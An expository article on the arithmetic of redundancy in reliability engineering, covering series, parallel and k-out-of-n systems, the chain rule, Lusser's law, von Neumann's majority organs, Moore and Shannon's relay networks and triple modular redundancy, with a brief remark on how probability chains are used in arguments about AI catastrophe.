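# Series, parallel and k-out-of-n systems: the arithmetic of redundancy and its use in arguments about AI catastrophe

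## What a reliability block diagram shows

Reliability engineering is the study of how likely equipment is to work when needed. Engineers usually know more about the parts of a machine than about the whole, since a new plant may use a model of pump that has already run for years in a hundred others. A reliability block diagram is the standard drawing of which combinations of working parts keep a system working. If engineers know the probability that each part works, they can use the diagram to calculate the probability that the system works. The reliability of a part or a system, p, is the probability that it works when needed, and its failure probability is q = 1 − p.

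### Blocks and paths

A reliability block diagram shows each part of a system as a block that is either working or failed. Lines join the blocks between a start point on the left and an end point on the right. The system works if and only if at least one route from left to right passes only through working blocks (Huseby and Dahl, 2017, *Risk- and Reliability Analysis with Applications*, a University of Oslo course text). *Reliability Block Diagrams*, in the Applied R&M (reliability and maintainability) Manual for Defence Systems, compares each block to a switch that is closed while the part works and open once it has failed, so the system works as long as current can cross the diagram.

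Blocks on a single line form a series system, which works only if every part works. The manual's example is the power train of a car, which consists of the engine, the gearbox with its drive links, and two wheels. Blocks on separate branches form a parallel system, which works if at least one part works. Most real systems mix the two. In a stereo example from the University of Texas, the player, the amplifier and at least one of two speakers must work, so the line runs through the player and the amplifier and then splits into a branch for each speaker.

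A k-out-of-n system lies between these extremes. It has n parts and works if at least k of them work. For example, a lorry might have four rear wheels on each side, any three of which can carry that side's load. Each side is then a 3-out-of-4 system, and the two sides are in series because the lorry needs both. Engineers call a system redundant if it has more parts than its task needs, so that some can fail without the system failing.

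A diagram of a 2-out-of-3 system can have three parallel branches, the first holding blocks 1 and 2, the second 1 and 3, and the third 2 and 3. Each block appears twice although the machine contains only one of each part, so Huseby and Dahl warn against reading such a diagram as a picture of a physical system.

### Logic and layout

The warning applies even to the simplest diagrams. An exercise in Castanier's course slides, *Reliability Block Diagram (RBD)*, describes two safety valves that sit one behind the other on the same pipe. Both are normally open, and both close automatically in an emergency to shut the process down. The exercise is to work out what the block diagram looks like.

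Two valves installed one after the other in a pipe can be drawn in series or in parallel, depending on what counts as the system working. If the system must stop the flow, one closed valve is enough, so the blocks are drawn in parallel. If it must let liquid through, both valves must be open, so the blocks are drawn in series.

The defence manual recommends drawing a separate diagram for each way a part can fail. Its example is two capacitors wired in series. If either one fails open circuit, the output is cut, so the diagram for that failure is a series one. The diagram for a short-circuit failure is parallel, because the other capacitor still works, at least if one capacitor is enough to give some output.

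A system's diagram can also change during a mission. Suppose two batteries power a mission that needs little current in its early phase and a lot in its late phase. Either battery is enough in the early phase (parallel), but the late phase needs both (series). The manual favors the series diagram for the mission as a whole, because if a battery dies early and can't be repaired, the late phase will fail.

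A reliability block diagram represents a system performing one function under one set of conditions, so two people can draw different but equally correct diagrams of the same hardware if they assume different functions or conditions.

### Independence and the three formulas

Calculating a system's reliability from a diagram requires some knowledge of how the parts' failures relate to each other. The usual assumption is independence, meaning that knowing one part has failed doesn't change the failure probability of the others. TU Berlin's *System Reliability* defines it similarly and adds that it is a modelling assumption, not a law of physics.

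With three or more parts, each pair can be independent without all the parts being independent together. For example, two lamps are each lit half the time, independently, and a circuit lights a third lamp exactly when the first two are both on or both off. Any two of these lamps are independent, but all three are lit together a quarter of the time, while the product of their probabilities is an eighth. Huseby and Dahl's version of the condition rules out such cases by requiring the probability of every complete pattern of working and failed parts to equal the product of the separate probabilities, with a p for each working part and a q for each failed one.

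The formulas follow quickly. A series system works in exactly one pattern, the one in which every part works, so

series reliability = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

A parallel system fails in exactly one pattern, the one in which every part has failed. That pattern has probability q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, and the system works in all other cases:

parallel reliability = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

For a k-out-of-n system, suppose first that all parts have the same p. Any particular set of i working parts, with the remaining n − i failed, has probability pⁱqⁿ⁻ⁱ. The number of ways to choose such a set is the binomial coefficient C(n, i), which is 3 for choosing two parts out of three. No two patterns can occur at once, so their probabilities add up, and the system works whenever i is k or more:

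k-out-of-n reliability = the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) pⁱqⁿ⁻ⁱ.

The series and parallel formulas are special cases of this last one. When k = n, the sum has only one term, pⁿ, the probability that all parts work, so a series system is an n-out-of-n system. When k = 1, the sum includes every term except qⁿ, the probability that no parts work, so a parallel system is a 1-out-of-n system.

If three independent blocks each work with probability 0.9, all three work with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, exactly two with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243, exactly one with probability 3 × 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.027, and none with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. A series system needs all three blocks, so its reliability is 0.729. A 2-out-of-3 system also works when exactly two blocks work, so its reliability is 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972. A parallel system fails only when all three blocks fail, so its reliability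 is 0.999. A single block has a reliability of 0.9 and a parallel pair 0.99, so the second block adds 0.09 and the third adds only 0.009.

If the parts have different reliabilities, a method from Huseby and Dahl's exercises replaces the binomial sum. It multiplies together one expression, q + p·y, for each part, where p is the part's reliability and q = 1 − p. In the product, the coefficient of yⁱ is the probability that exactly i parts work. For reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the product is 0.006 + 0.092y + 0.398y² + 0.504y³. A 2-out-of-3 system of these parts therefore has reliability 0.398 + 0.504 = 0.902.

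These results depend a good deal on the assumption that blocks fail independently. Without it, as Huseby and Dahl point out, the reliabilities of the parts only set upper and lower bounds on the reliability of the system. If three blocks each have a reliability of 0.9 and their failures never overlap, a series system fails in 0.3 of all cases and works in the other 0.7. If the failures always coincide, every arrangement works in 0.9 of cases and redundancy adds no reliability. The 2-out-of-3 system does worst when exactly two blocks always fail together.

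| Three blocks, each with p = 0.9 | Works if | Reliability if independent | Range if the failures may be related in any way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series (3-out-of-3) | all three work | 0.729 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| 2-out-of-3 | at least two work | 0.972 | 0.85 to 1 |
| Parallel (1-out-of-3) | at least one works | 0.999 | 0.9 to 1 |

The same formulas can be applied to larger diagrams one group at a time. In their lecture slides *Reliability of Safety-Critical Systems*, Lundteigen and Rausand (2015) model an emergency shutdown function with three pressure sensors voting 2-out-of-3, one logic unit, and two shutdown valves, either of which is enough. The three groups are in series. If every part had a reliability of 0.9 and all were independent, the sensors would contribute 0.972, the logic unit 0.9 and the valves 0.99, for a product of about 0.866, with most of the loss coming from the logic unit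 because it has no backup.

The procedure can give the wrong answer, though, when a diagram repeats a block. Each of the three branches in the 2-out-of-3 drawing has reliability 0.9² = 0.81. If the branches were independent, the parallel formula would give the system a reliability of 1 − 0.19³, or about 0.993. The correct figure is 0.972, because each branch shares a block with each of the others, so the branches tend to fail together. NTNU's *Reliability Block Diagram (RDB)*, an appendix to a Norwegian university text, corrects for this by writing each part's state as 1 if it works and 0 if it has failed, multiplying the expression out, and replacing any square of a state with the state itself (1² = 1 and 0² = 0). Substituting p for each state then gives 3p² − 2p³, which is 0.972 for p = 0.9.

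The two valves can now have numbers as well. Suppose that each valve sticks shut with probability 0.05 and sticks open with probability 0.2, independently of its neighbour. A row of n such valves cannot pass water if at least one sticks shut, and cannot stop it if all of them stick open. These two failures exclude each other. Course notes from Auburn University derive the result for a row of switches, and with the valve figures it reads

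reliability = 0.95ⁿ − 0.2ⁿ.

Reliability is 0.75 with one valve, 0.8625 with two, about 0.849 with three and about 0.813 with four. A second valve helps because it can still close if the first sticks open. A third does more harm than good because it can also stick shut. The same trade-off applies to any added part that is in parallel for one job and in series for another.

### The chain rule

Parts that are not independent still obey a multiplication rule, and it needs one more idea. The conditional probability of B given A, P(B | A), is the probability of B among the cases in which A happens. In symbols, P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A). Multiply both sides by P(A) and the result is

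P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

A third event extends the product by one factor, conditional on both of the earlier events:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

The pattern continues for any number of events and is called the chain rule of probability. It follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds whether or not the events are independent or cause one another. The earlier events must have a joint probability above zero, because otherwise the later factors are undefined. The events can come in any order, provided that each factor is conditional on all the events before it.

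Multiplying is therefore always valid. When people object that someone "just multiplied the probabilities", the mistake, if there is one, is using unconditional probabilities where conditional ones were needed. The two are equal when the events are independent.

A component's conditional and unconditional probabilities of failure can differ greatly. Suppose two pumps each have a reliability of 0.9, and the second works in 96 per cent of the cases in which the first does, as it might if both draw on one power supply. Both then work with probability 0.9 × 0.96 = 0.864, whereas multiplying their unconditional reliabilities would give 0.81. Each pump works while the other fails with probability 0.9 − 0.864 = 0.036, so both fail with probability 1 − 0.864 − 2 × 0.036 = 0.064. Given that the first has failed, the second fails with probability 0.064 / 0.1 = 0.64, compared with 0.1 overall.

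The independent calculation overstates the probability of failure if the task needs both pumps and understates it if the task needs only one, giving 0.01 in the second case when the true figure is 0.064. According to TU Berlin's notes, the independence formulas give over-optimistic results when failures tend to occur together. This is true for parallel blocks, but for series blocks the formulas are usually too pessimistic, as they are for the two pumps. Dependence can also make parts less likely to succeed together. When one part's success uses up something another part needs, the second is less likely to succeed, and multiplying the unconditional p's overstates the reliability of a series system.

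The mistake is easiest to make when the factors are estimates rather than measurements. Someone who wants to build a house might give an even chance to each of three events: the council grants a permit, a bank lends the money, and a contractor signs. The product is 0.125. But banks lend more readily against a permit, and contractors sign more readily when the permit and the loan are in hand. If those conditional probabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, the house goes ahead with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, nearly three times as much. Each even chance may have been a good estimate of how likely that event was overall, but the chain rule requires the probability of each event given the ones before it.

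### Success, failure and two kinds of chain

Castanier calls the block diagram a "success-oriented graph", but describing a system by its successes is a convention. Every statement about what makes a system work can be restated as one about what makes it fail. For example, "the system works only if all its parts work" means the same as "the system fails if any part fails", and "the system works if any part works" means the same as "the system fails only if all its parts fail".

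Huseby and Dahl turn this into a formal operation. They define a dual system by swapping the labels, so that each part of the dual functions when the original part has failed, and the whole dual functions exactly when the original system has failed. The dual of a series system is a parallel system, and vice versa. Taking the dual twice gives back the original system. A k-out-of-n system fails once n − k + 1 parts have failed, so the lorry's 3-out-of-4 wheel group fails when it loses a second wheel. A 2-out-of-3 system is its own dual, because any two working parts keep it working and any two failed parts make it fail.

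The diagram can be read in terms of success or failure, and the probabilities agree. If three independent blocks in series each work with probability 0.9, the system works with probability 0.729 and fails with probability 1 − 0.729 = 0.271. An argument that "all the conditions must hold" also needs to name the outcome that requires them. A long list of requirements makes that outcome less likely, which is reassuring only if the outcome is bad.

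Everyday use of the word "chain" blurs this distinction. An anchor chain holds only if every link holds, so a single break makes it fail. An accident inquiry may reconstruct a chain of events: the alarm was off, the operator was away, and the relief valve had jammed. The accident needed all of these events, so the absence of any one would have prevented it.

If each of an anchor chain's four links has a probability of 0.1 of breaking, independently of the others, the chain holds with probability 0.9⁴, about 0.656, and fails with probability 0.344. If an accident requires four safeguards to fail, each independently with probability 0.1, it happens with probability 0.1⁴, or 0.0001. Both calculations multiply four probabilities, but the first product is the probability that the chain holds, while the second is the probability that the accident happens. The chain's failure is more than 3,000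 times as likely as the accident. In a reliability block diagram, the links are in series and the safeguards are in parallel.

Writers on AI catastrophe use both senses. Some describe catastrophe as a chain of events that must all occur, and multiplying the probabilities of those events tends to give a low probability of catastrophe. Others describe survival as a chain of links that must all hold, so multiplying tends to give a low probability of survival. Writers can reach these opposite results even where they agree about much of the world.

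## Long series of parts and the first proofs that redundancy works, 1940s to 1956

Multiplying probabilities became a practical matter for engineers in the 1940s, when they were building missiles and radar sets from hundreds or thousands of parts that all had to work. Such machines failed often, even if every part was reliable.

### Lusser's law

Engineers call the product formula for series systems Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, a German engineer who worked on the V-1 flying bomb. It displaced the weakest-link view that a system is as reliable as its least reliable part, so engineers should find that part and improve it.

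The weakest-link view is correct if the weakest part fails whenever any other part does, as when the load on a chain slowly grows. If failures are independent, different parts fail on different occasions and each part adds to the risk, so two parts with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 make a series system with a reliability of 0.72, lower than either.

Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, tell the usual story of how the product law originated. Wernher von Braun's group was developing the V-1 during the war, and its first ten missiles all exploded on the launching pad or came down too soon, despite attempts to provide high-quality parts. The group brought in Lusser, a mathematician, as a consultant, and he quickly derived the law.

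Other accounts conflict with parts of this. Von Braun worked on the V-2 rocket during the war, while the aircraft maker Fieseler developed the V-1. According to Normandy1944.info's *Robert Lusser*, Lusser joined Fieseler in 1942 and was one of the V-1's principal engineers, so he is unlikely to have been an outside consultant. The same page dates the law to his later work in the United States, where he did work with von Braun. GlobalSpec's *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* says he recognised the need for reliability engineering in 1941, before he joined Fieseler. Rausand and Haugen, in *History of Risk Assessment*, credit the formula to both Lusser and his colleague Erich Pieruschka.

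Lusser very probably worked on the V-1 and later made the law known among American missile engineers. It is uncertain when he first used it and whether ten failed missiles prompted him to. The mathematics behind it, the multiplication rule for independent events, is centuries older. In the mid-1950s, Lusser headed the reliability section at Redstone Arsenal, the US Army's missile centre in Alabama. The American Spectator's *Lusser’s Law* reports that he always suspected rocket propulsion could not be made reliable enough.

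His pessimism has some basis in the arithmetic. If 400 independent parts in series each have a reliability of 0.99, the system's reliability is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.018. On the weakest-link view, it would be 0.99. Replacing one part with a perfect one barely changes the result, but cutting every part's failure probability to 0.001 raises the system's reliability to 0.67.

Engineers can also start from the reliability they want, R, and work out what each of n equal parts needs:

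p = R^(1/n).

For a series of 1,000 parts to have a reliability of 0.9, each part needs a reliability of about 0.9999, or roughly one failure in 9,500 uses. For the system to reach 0.99, each part can fail only about once in 100,000 uses. Such low failure rates are hard to verify. To be 95 per cent confident that a part fails no more than once in 10,000 uses, an engineer has to see about 30,000 uses without a failure.

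American engineers nevertheless concentrated on better parts. Høyland and Rausand describe demands for better raw materials and designs, which raised the reliability of whole systems. Vacuum tubes were a particular problem in military radar. In the early 1950s the US Department of Defense set up an advisory group on electronic equipment, which recommended improving components, setting quality requirements for suppliers and collecting data on failures in the field.

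### Constant failure rates

A part's reliability also depends on how long it has to run. Its failure rate, λ, is the probability per hour that a working part fails in the next short interval. If λ is constant, a working tube that has run for a thousand hours is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one.

The formula for a constant rate comes from dividing the running time t into many short intervals of length d. The part survives each interval with probability 1 − λd, given that it survived the earlier ones. By the chain rule, it survives all t/d intervals with probability (1 − λd)^(t/d). As the intervals get shorter, this approaches

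R(t) = exp(−λt),

where exp(x) means e to the power x and e is about 2.718. One part running for a long time is therefore like a long series system whose parts are stretches of time.

If several independent parts are in series, their reliabilities multiply, so the exponents add:

exp(−λ₁t) × exp(−λ₂t) × … = exp(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)t).

The failure rate of a series system is the sum of the rates of its parts. If 1,000 parts each fail at a rate of one per million hours, the system fails at a rate of one per thousand hours. On a 100-hour mission, each part survives with probability 0.9999 and the system with probability 0.905. The system's average time to failure is 1,000 hours, but it has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting that long.

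Real parts often have a higher failure rate at first, when manufacturing defects show up, and again late in life, when they wear out. The rule of adding rates also applies only to series systems. A parallel pair of new parts starts with a failure rate of zero, because both parts must fail before the pair does, and its rate rises towards λ as it becomes likely that one part has already failed.

### Von Neumann's majority organs

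Computers greatly increased the need for reliable parts. In a 1948 lecture quoted in *Von Neumann's critique of automata theory and logic in computer science*, the mathematician John von Neumann estimated that a fast machine might need 10¹² operations to solve one problem, so the probability of error in each operation would have to be well below 10⁻¹². Engineers at the time considered a telephone relay excellent if it failed once in 10⁹ operations. At that rate, the calculation would contain about a thousand errors.

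One alternative to better parts was to use more of them and take a majority vote. The physicists Keith Brueckner and Murray Gell-Mann were working on this at the University of Illinois in 1951, with von Neumann as a consultant. Gell-Mann recalled in an interview on Web of Stories that they considered units only slightly more likely to work correctly than not. They hoped to show that adding more voting units would improve the result exponentially.

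But the parts that count the votes can fail too. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, compared this to asking who will watch the watchman. Von Neumann (1952) gave a solution in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures at the California Institute of Technology that appeared in print in 1956.

Von Neumann called his basic components organs and assumed that each one gives the wrong output with probability ε, independently of everything else. He first showed that errors accumulate without correction. A simple memory organ feeds its output back into itself, and each cycle brings another chance of error. If it starts out correct, the probability that it is still correct after s cycles is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ. With ε = 0.005, this is about 0.68 after 100 cycles and 0.503 after 500, which is barely better than chance.

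His remedy was the majority organ, which has three inputs and passes on the signal that at least two of them carry. Suppose that three copies of a machine feed one such organ and that each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. At least two copies are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The organ can also err itself, which either spoils a correct majority or accidentally repairs a wrong one. The new error probability is

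η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

The designer can then triplicate the improved machine and vote again. If ε is 0.01 and each machine starts with an error probability of 0.1, the first round reduces it to 0.037, the second to 0.014 and the third to 0.0106. Further rounds bring it towards 0.0103 but no lower. The final output comes from a single organ, so the machine cannot be more reliable than that organ.

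If ε is 0.2, the same procedure increases the error. An error probability of 0.1 becomes 0.217 after one round and 0.272 after two, and it keeps rising towards one half. A perfect three-way vote multiplies a small advantage over an even chance by 1.5, while errors in the organ multiply it by 1 − 2ε. The advantage therefore grows only if 1.5 × (1 − 2ε) is greater than 1, which requires ε below 1/6. Above this threshold, repeating the vote cannot help, however many copies there are. The threshold depends on the design, and the same calculation gives about 0.23 for organs with five inputs.

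The threshold of 1/6 also assumes that the three inputs should agree. In a working computer, majority organs also do the calculating, and their correct inputs may then differ, so an error on a single line can change the output. Von Neumann could guarantee only that the error probability after such a step is at most ε + 3η. He therefore put a vote among three copies before each calculating step, and proved that this keeps errors under control if ε is below 0.0073. For example, if ε is 0.0041, the final error probability is 2 per cent.

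This first construction is useless in practice because every additional step in the calculation roughly triples the number of organs required. A calculation 160 steps deep would need about 3¹⁶⁰, or 2 × 10⁷⁶, organs, which von Neumann remarked was somewhat more than the supposed number of electrons in the universe.

### Bundles of lines

Von Neumann's second construction, which he called multiplexing, replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires carrying the same message. The bundle means "yes" if at least 93 per cent of its wires carry a pulse and "no" if at most 7 per cent do. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. The answer no longer comes from one last organ, so that organ's reliability no longer limits the reliability of the whole system, but whatever reads the answer has to interpret a whole bundle of wires.

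When a calculation combines two bundles that each have a few wrong wires, the errors roughly add, because the wrong wires can affect different places in the output. After each calculating step, the signal passes through a restoring organ, a bank of small circuits that moves a nearly unanimous bundle closer to unanimity. In the version with majority organs, each organ takes three wires from the bundle and outputs the majority value. If a fraction α of the wires is wrong, about 3α² − 2α³ of the outputs are wrong. With perfect organs, an error level of 20 per cent would fall to 10.4 per cent after one pass, 3 per cent after two and 0.27 per cent after three.

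For the full calculation, von Neumann used a different organ, the Sheffer stroke, which sends a pulse unless both of its inputs carry one. Copies of it are enough to build any logical network. With these organs and his choice of the 7 and 93 per cent levels, the threshold is ε = 0.0107. Larger bundles make malfunction much less likely when ε is below this threshold, as his figures for ε = 0.005 show. At or above it, the probability of malfunction stays above some fixed level however large the bundle.

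| Wires in each bundle | Probability of malfunction per operation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

A later editor recalculated these probabilities and got slightly larger values, but the difference has little effect on the bundle size a machine needs.

His main example was a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating once every 5 microseconds, that should run for eight hours between errors. In eight hours the tubes perform about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations, so the probability of malfunction in each operation must be about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. This requires replacing each line with a bundle of 14,000 wires. Including the restoring organs, the machine needs three organs for every wire in a bundle, so a machine of 2,500 organs would grow to about 105 million. Increasing each bundle by a quarter, to 17,500 wires, would make the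 machine 1,600 times as reliable.

Von Neumann considered this impractical for the technology of his time but not for nerve cells, which are small and numerous. He estimated that a nervous system with 10¹³ basic organs could run for 10,000 years between serious errors if it had 28,000 copies of each line. But the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with the result, because he had to assume better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

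### Moore and Shannon's relays

The threshold disappears if the parts that combine the copies cannot fail. In *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, Moore and Shannon (1956) studied relays, which are switches that close a contact when current flows through a coil. They proved that enough relays, suitably arranged, make a circuit as reliable as desired, however unreliable the relays are. *How Reliable are Compositions of Series and Parallel Networks Compared with Hammocks?* describes their method as replacing a single switch with a network of identical switches between the same two terminals.

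A contact can fail by staying open when it should close or by closing when it should stay open. As with valves in a pipe, adding a second contact in series makes the circuit less likely to close by mistake but more likely to stay open by mistake. Four contacts can reduce both errors if they are arranged in two parallel branches, each with two contacts in series.

Let p be the probability that a contact is closed. Both contacts on a branch are closed with probability p², and current can pass unless both branches are interrupted. The network is therefore closed with probability

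h(p) = 1 − (1 − p²)² = 2p² − p⁴.

Suppose each contact fails to close with probability 0.1 when it should be closed, and closes falsely with probability 0.1 when it should be open. When the contacts should be closed, p is 0.9 and h(p) is 0.9639, so the network fails to close with probability 0.0361. When they should be open, p is 0.1 and the network closes falsely with probability h(0.1) = 0.0199.

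The next step is composition, which *Fast Reliability Ranking of Matchstick Minimal Networks* (2019) credits Moore and Shannon with introducing. Each of the four contacts is itself a switch, so an engineer can replace it with another copy of the four-contact network. The new network has 16 contacts, and its probability of being closed is h(h(p)). Repeating the replacement gives these results:

| Contacts | Probability of failing to close | Probability of closing falsely |
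|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.036 | 0.020 |
| 16 | 0.0050 | 0.00079 |
| 64 | 0.00010 | 0.0000013 |
| 256 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.1 × 10⁻¹² |

When an error probability q is small, each round reduces it to about 4q² for a failure to close and 2q² for a false closure. Because q is squared, each round roughly doubles the number of zeros after the decimal point, but it also quadruples the number of contacts.

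The curve h(p) crosses the line h(p) = p at about p = 0.618. Composing h with itself repeatedly pushes any higher p towards 1 and any lower p towards 0. Von Neumann had found the same curve for a restoring organ that he built from Sheffer strokes.

Very poor relays need a different first step. Suppose a contact is closed with probability 0.6 when its coil carries current and 0.4 when it does not. Both figures are below 0.618, so repeated composition of the original network would leave the circuit almost always open in either case. The dual network, two parallel pairs in series, changes the probabilities to 0.706 and 0.410, which are on opposite sides of 0.618. Repeated composition of the original network can then bring them as close to 1 and 0 as the designer likes. The method works only if the two initial probabilities differ, because otherwise the state of the contact gives no information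 about whether the coil carries current.

The same is not true of von Neumann's organs, because each voting or restoring circuit is itself built from organs that add new errors. In the relay networks, only the contacts can fail, and the wiring that combines them into one result is assumed to be perfect.

### Independence in both proofs

Both proofs multiply the probabilities of separate failures. In the relay network, the probability that both contacts on a branch are closed is p² only if the contacts behave independently for a given coil signal. If one coil moved all four contacts, a break in that coil would leave them all open, and the two branches would offer no protection against that break.

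Von Neumann assumed that malfunctions were independent because this was simpler, but he wrote that it would be "a good deal more realistic" to let them depend on each other and on the state of the network. At the end of his discussion, he also called it unrealistic to give every organ the same constant probability of error ε, since that probability may vary with the inputs, with time and from organ to organ.

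His design contains one safeguard against dependence. When a circuit splits one output into several wires, they all carry any error in that output, so a vote among them would be worthless. He therefore placed a scrambling stage before each restoring organ to send wires from a common source to different organs. This spreads out errors already in the bundle, but it does not protect against a cause that makes most of the organs fail at once. If a power surge caused such a failure in one operation out of a billion, the probability of malfunction would be at least 10⁻⁹, however many wires the bundles had. That is about 14,000 times what his 2,500-tube computer could tolerate.

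## Voting systems and the shrinking gain from each added part, 1960s and 1970s

Von Neumann's bundles needed thousands of copies of every line. In the 1960s computer designers turned to a scheme that used only three copies and a vote, while mathematicians worked out general rules for how much voting and spare parts can improve reliability. Nearly all of these results still assume that parts fail independently.

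### Triple modular redundancy

*The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) addressed the need for computers on space and military missions during which nobody could make repairs. A typical mission required a 95 per cent chance of running for a hundred hours without failure, but existing computers lasted only about a hundred hours on average. Without redundancy, every component would have had to last about twenty times as long.

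In triple modular redundancy, three identical modules do the same work, and von Neumann's majority organ, here called a voting circuit, outputs the majority answer. A module can be anything from a single logic gate to a whole computer. Von Neumann was mainly concerned with temporary errors, while Lyons and Vanderkulk were mainly concerned with components that fail permanently.

If the voting circuit is perfect and each module has reliability p, the binomial formula gives the trio a reliability of 3p² − 2p³. The gain over a single module is

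3p² − 2p³ − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The first two factors are positive for any p between 0 and 1, so the sign depends on the third. Voting improves reliability if p is above 0.5 and reduces it if p is below 0.5. For example, three modules that each have a reliability of 0.3 form a trio with a reliability of only 0.216. For very good modules, the trio's failure probability is about 3q², because any of three pairs of modules could fail together.

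A module's reliability falls as it runs, so even a good one eventually drops below 0.5. With a constant failure rate λ, p is exp(−λt), and the trio's reliability is

R(t) = 3 exp(−2λt) − 2 exp(−3λt).

The trio beats a single module only while exp(−λt) is above one half, which means until t = ln 2/λ, or 0.693/λ.

| Running time | One module | Trio with a perfect voter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01/λ | 0.990 | 0.9997 |
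| 0.1/λ | 0.905 | 0.975 |
| 0.693/λ | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1/λ | 0.368 | 0.306 |
| 2/λ | 0.135 | 0.050 |

The trio also has a shorter mean life than a single module. The first of its three modules fails after 1/(3λ) on average. The system then needs both remaining modules, and one of them fails after another 1/(2λ) on average. The total is 5/(6λ), compared with 1/λ for a single module. The last module may still be working when the trio fails, but the system cannot use it because its output is outvoted or has no other output to match.

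Mean life is therefore a poor guide to reliability on a short mission. At a hundredth of a module's mean life, the trio is less than a thirtieth as likely to have failed as a single module, even though its mean life is shorter.

### Smaller modules and imperfect voters

Lyons and Vanderkulk's mission lasted as long as the mean life of one computer. Over a mission that long, using three whole computers and a vote would have reduced reliability from 0.368 to 0.306.

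Their solution was to divide the computer into m modules, triplicate each one and vote after each. A small module has a much higher reliability over the same mission than the whole computer. If the unprotected computer has reliability R₀ and the modules are equally reliable, each has reliability r = R₀^(1/m). All m trios have to work, so the computer's reliability is

R = (3r² − 2r³)ᵐ.

For R₀ = 0.368, this gives a reliability of 0.77 with ten modules and 0.95 with sixty. If the voters never failed, a designer could bring reliability as close to 1 as desired by making the modules smaller.

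Real voters fail. Suppose a single voter has reliability v, and the answer is wrong whenever the voter fails. If each module has reliability p, the trio's reliability is then v(3p² − 2p³), which can never be higher than v. With v = 0.99, voting improves on a single module only if p is between about 0.51 and 0.99. Above that range, a single module without a voter is more reliable than the trio. If v is below 8/9, voting reduces reliability whatever the value of p.

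Lyons and Vanderkulk triplicated the voters as well, so that each of the three modules in a trio gets its input through its own voting circuitry. A voter failure then has the same effect as a failure of the module it feeds, and the formula needs only r × v in place of r. They considered 0.999 a reasonable value for v over one or two hundred hours. With that figure, their formula gives these results for the same computer:

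| Number of modules | Reliability of the computer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.306 |
| 10 | 0.769 |
| 67 | 0.952 |
| 1,000 | 0.988 |
| 10,000 | 0.964 |
| 100,000 | 0.737 |

Making the modules very small is counterproductive because each module adds voters that can fail. The best number of modules is roughly the number at which a module and its voting circuitry have equal failure rates. The voters then take up as much equipment as the three copies of the computer, so the machine is six times its original size. Using 67 modules requires only 3.2 times the original equipment and still meets the 95 per cent target.

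Some parts are awkward to triplicate. A computer's timing pulse generator sends its signal to many modules, and checking the signal at each one takes many voters. The designer could instead use three generators without voters, each driving one module in every trio. But if one generator fails, every trio loses a module, and the next module failure anywhere makes the computer fail.

Lyons and Vanderkulk found that, for generators with equal failure rates, three unvoted generators are better than one on missions shorter than about a fifth of the mean life that the modules driven by the generator would have as an unprotected series. On longer missions, a single generator is better. They also simulated a hypothetical computer on an IBM 704, drawing component failures until the machine failed. A design that used this rule to choose which unvoted units to triplicate was more reliable than one that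 triplicated all or none of them.

Triple modular redundancy with majority voting became a popular scheme for protecting computer logic, according to NASA.

### The S-shaped curve

A graph of 3p² − 2p³ against p is S-shaped. It starts below the diagonal, where the system is less reliable than one part, crosses it at p = 0.5 and stays above it until both reach 1. Birnbaum, Esary and Saunders (1961), in *Multi-Component Systems and Structures and Their Reliability*, showed that such curves are typical of a broad class of systems, including every k-out-of-n system with equally reliable, independent parts in which k is neither 1 nor n.

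A k-out-of-n system is more reliable than a single part only when the reliability of each part, p, is above a crossing point that depends on k. The crossing point is 0.232 for a 2-out-of-4 system and 0.768 for a 3-out-of-4 system. For a majority vote among an odd number of parts, it is always 0.5.

Kaufmann, Grouchko and Cruon (1977), in *Mathematical Models for the Study of the Reliability of Systems*, sort other systems of two or more parts in the same way, provided that repairing a part never causes a failure. If some part can keep the system working by itself, the curve lies above the diagonal, as it does for a parallel system. If some part can bring the system down by itself, the curve lies below the diagonal, as it does for a series system. If the system has neither kind of part, the curve is S-shaped.

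*Generalized S-Shapedness of Reliability Functions* credits the crossing property to Moore and Shannon, who had found an inequality for the slope of the curve in their work on relays. If h(p) is the system's reliability and h′(p) its slope, then

p(1 − p) h′(p) ≥ h(p)(1 − h(p)).

Where the curve crosses the diagonal, h(p) equals p, so its slope must be at least 1. The slope is greater than 1 for any system that depends on more than one part. The curve can therefore cross the diagonal only from below, and it crosses at most once because a second crossing would have to be from above.

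Esary and Proschan later found a simple proof of the inequality and extended the theory to parts with different reliabilities. Let S be the number of working parts, and let φ be 1 if the system works and 0 if it has failed. For equal independent parts, the left side of the inequality is the covariance of S and φ, which measures how far the two tend to rise together, and the right side is the variance of φ. The left side minus the right is the covariance of S − φ and φ. Repairing a part raises S by 1 and either raises φ by 1 or leaves it unchanged, so neither S − φ nor φ can fall. If the parts are independent, two quantities that never fall when a part is repaired cannot have a negative covariance, so the inequality holds.

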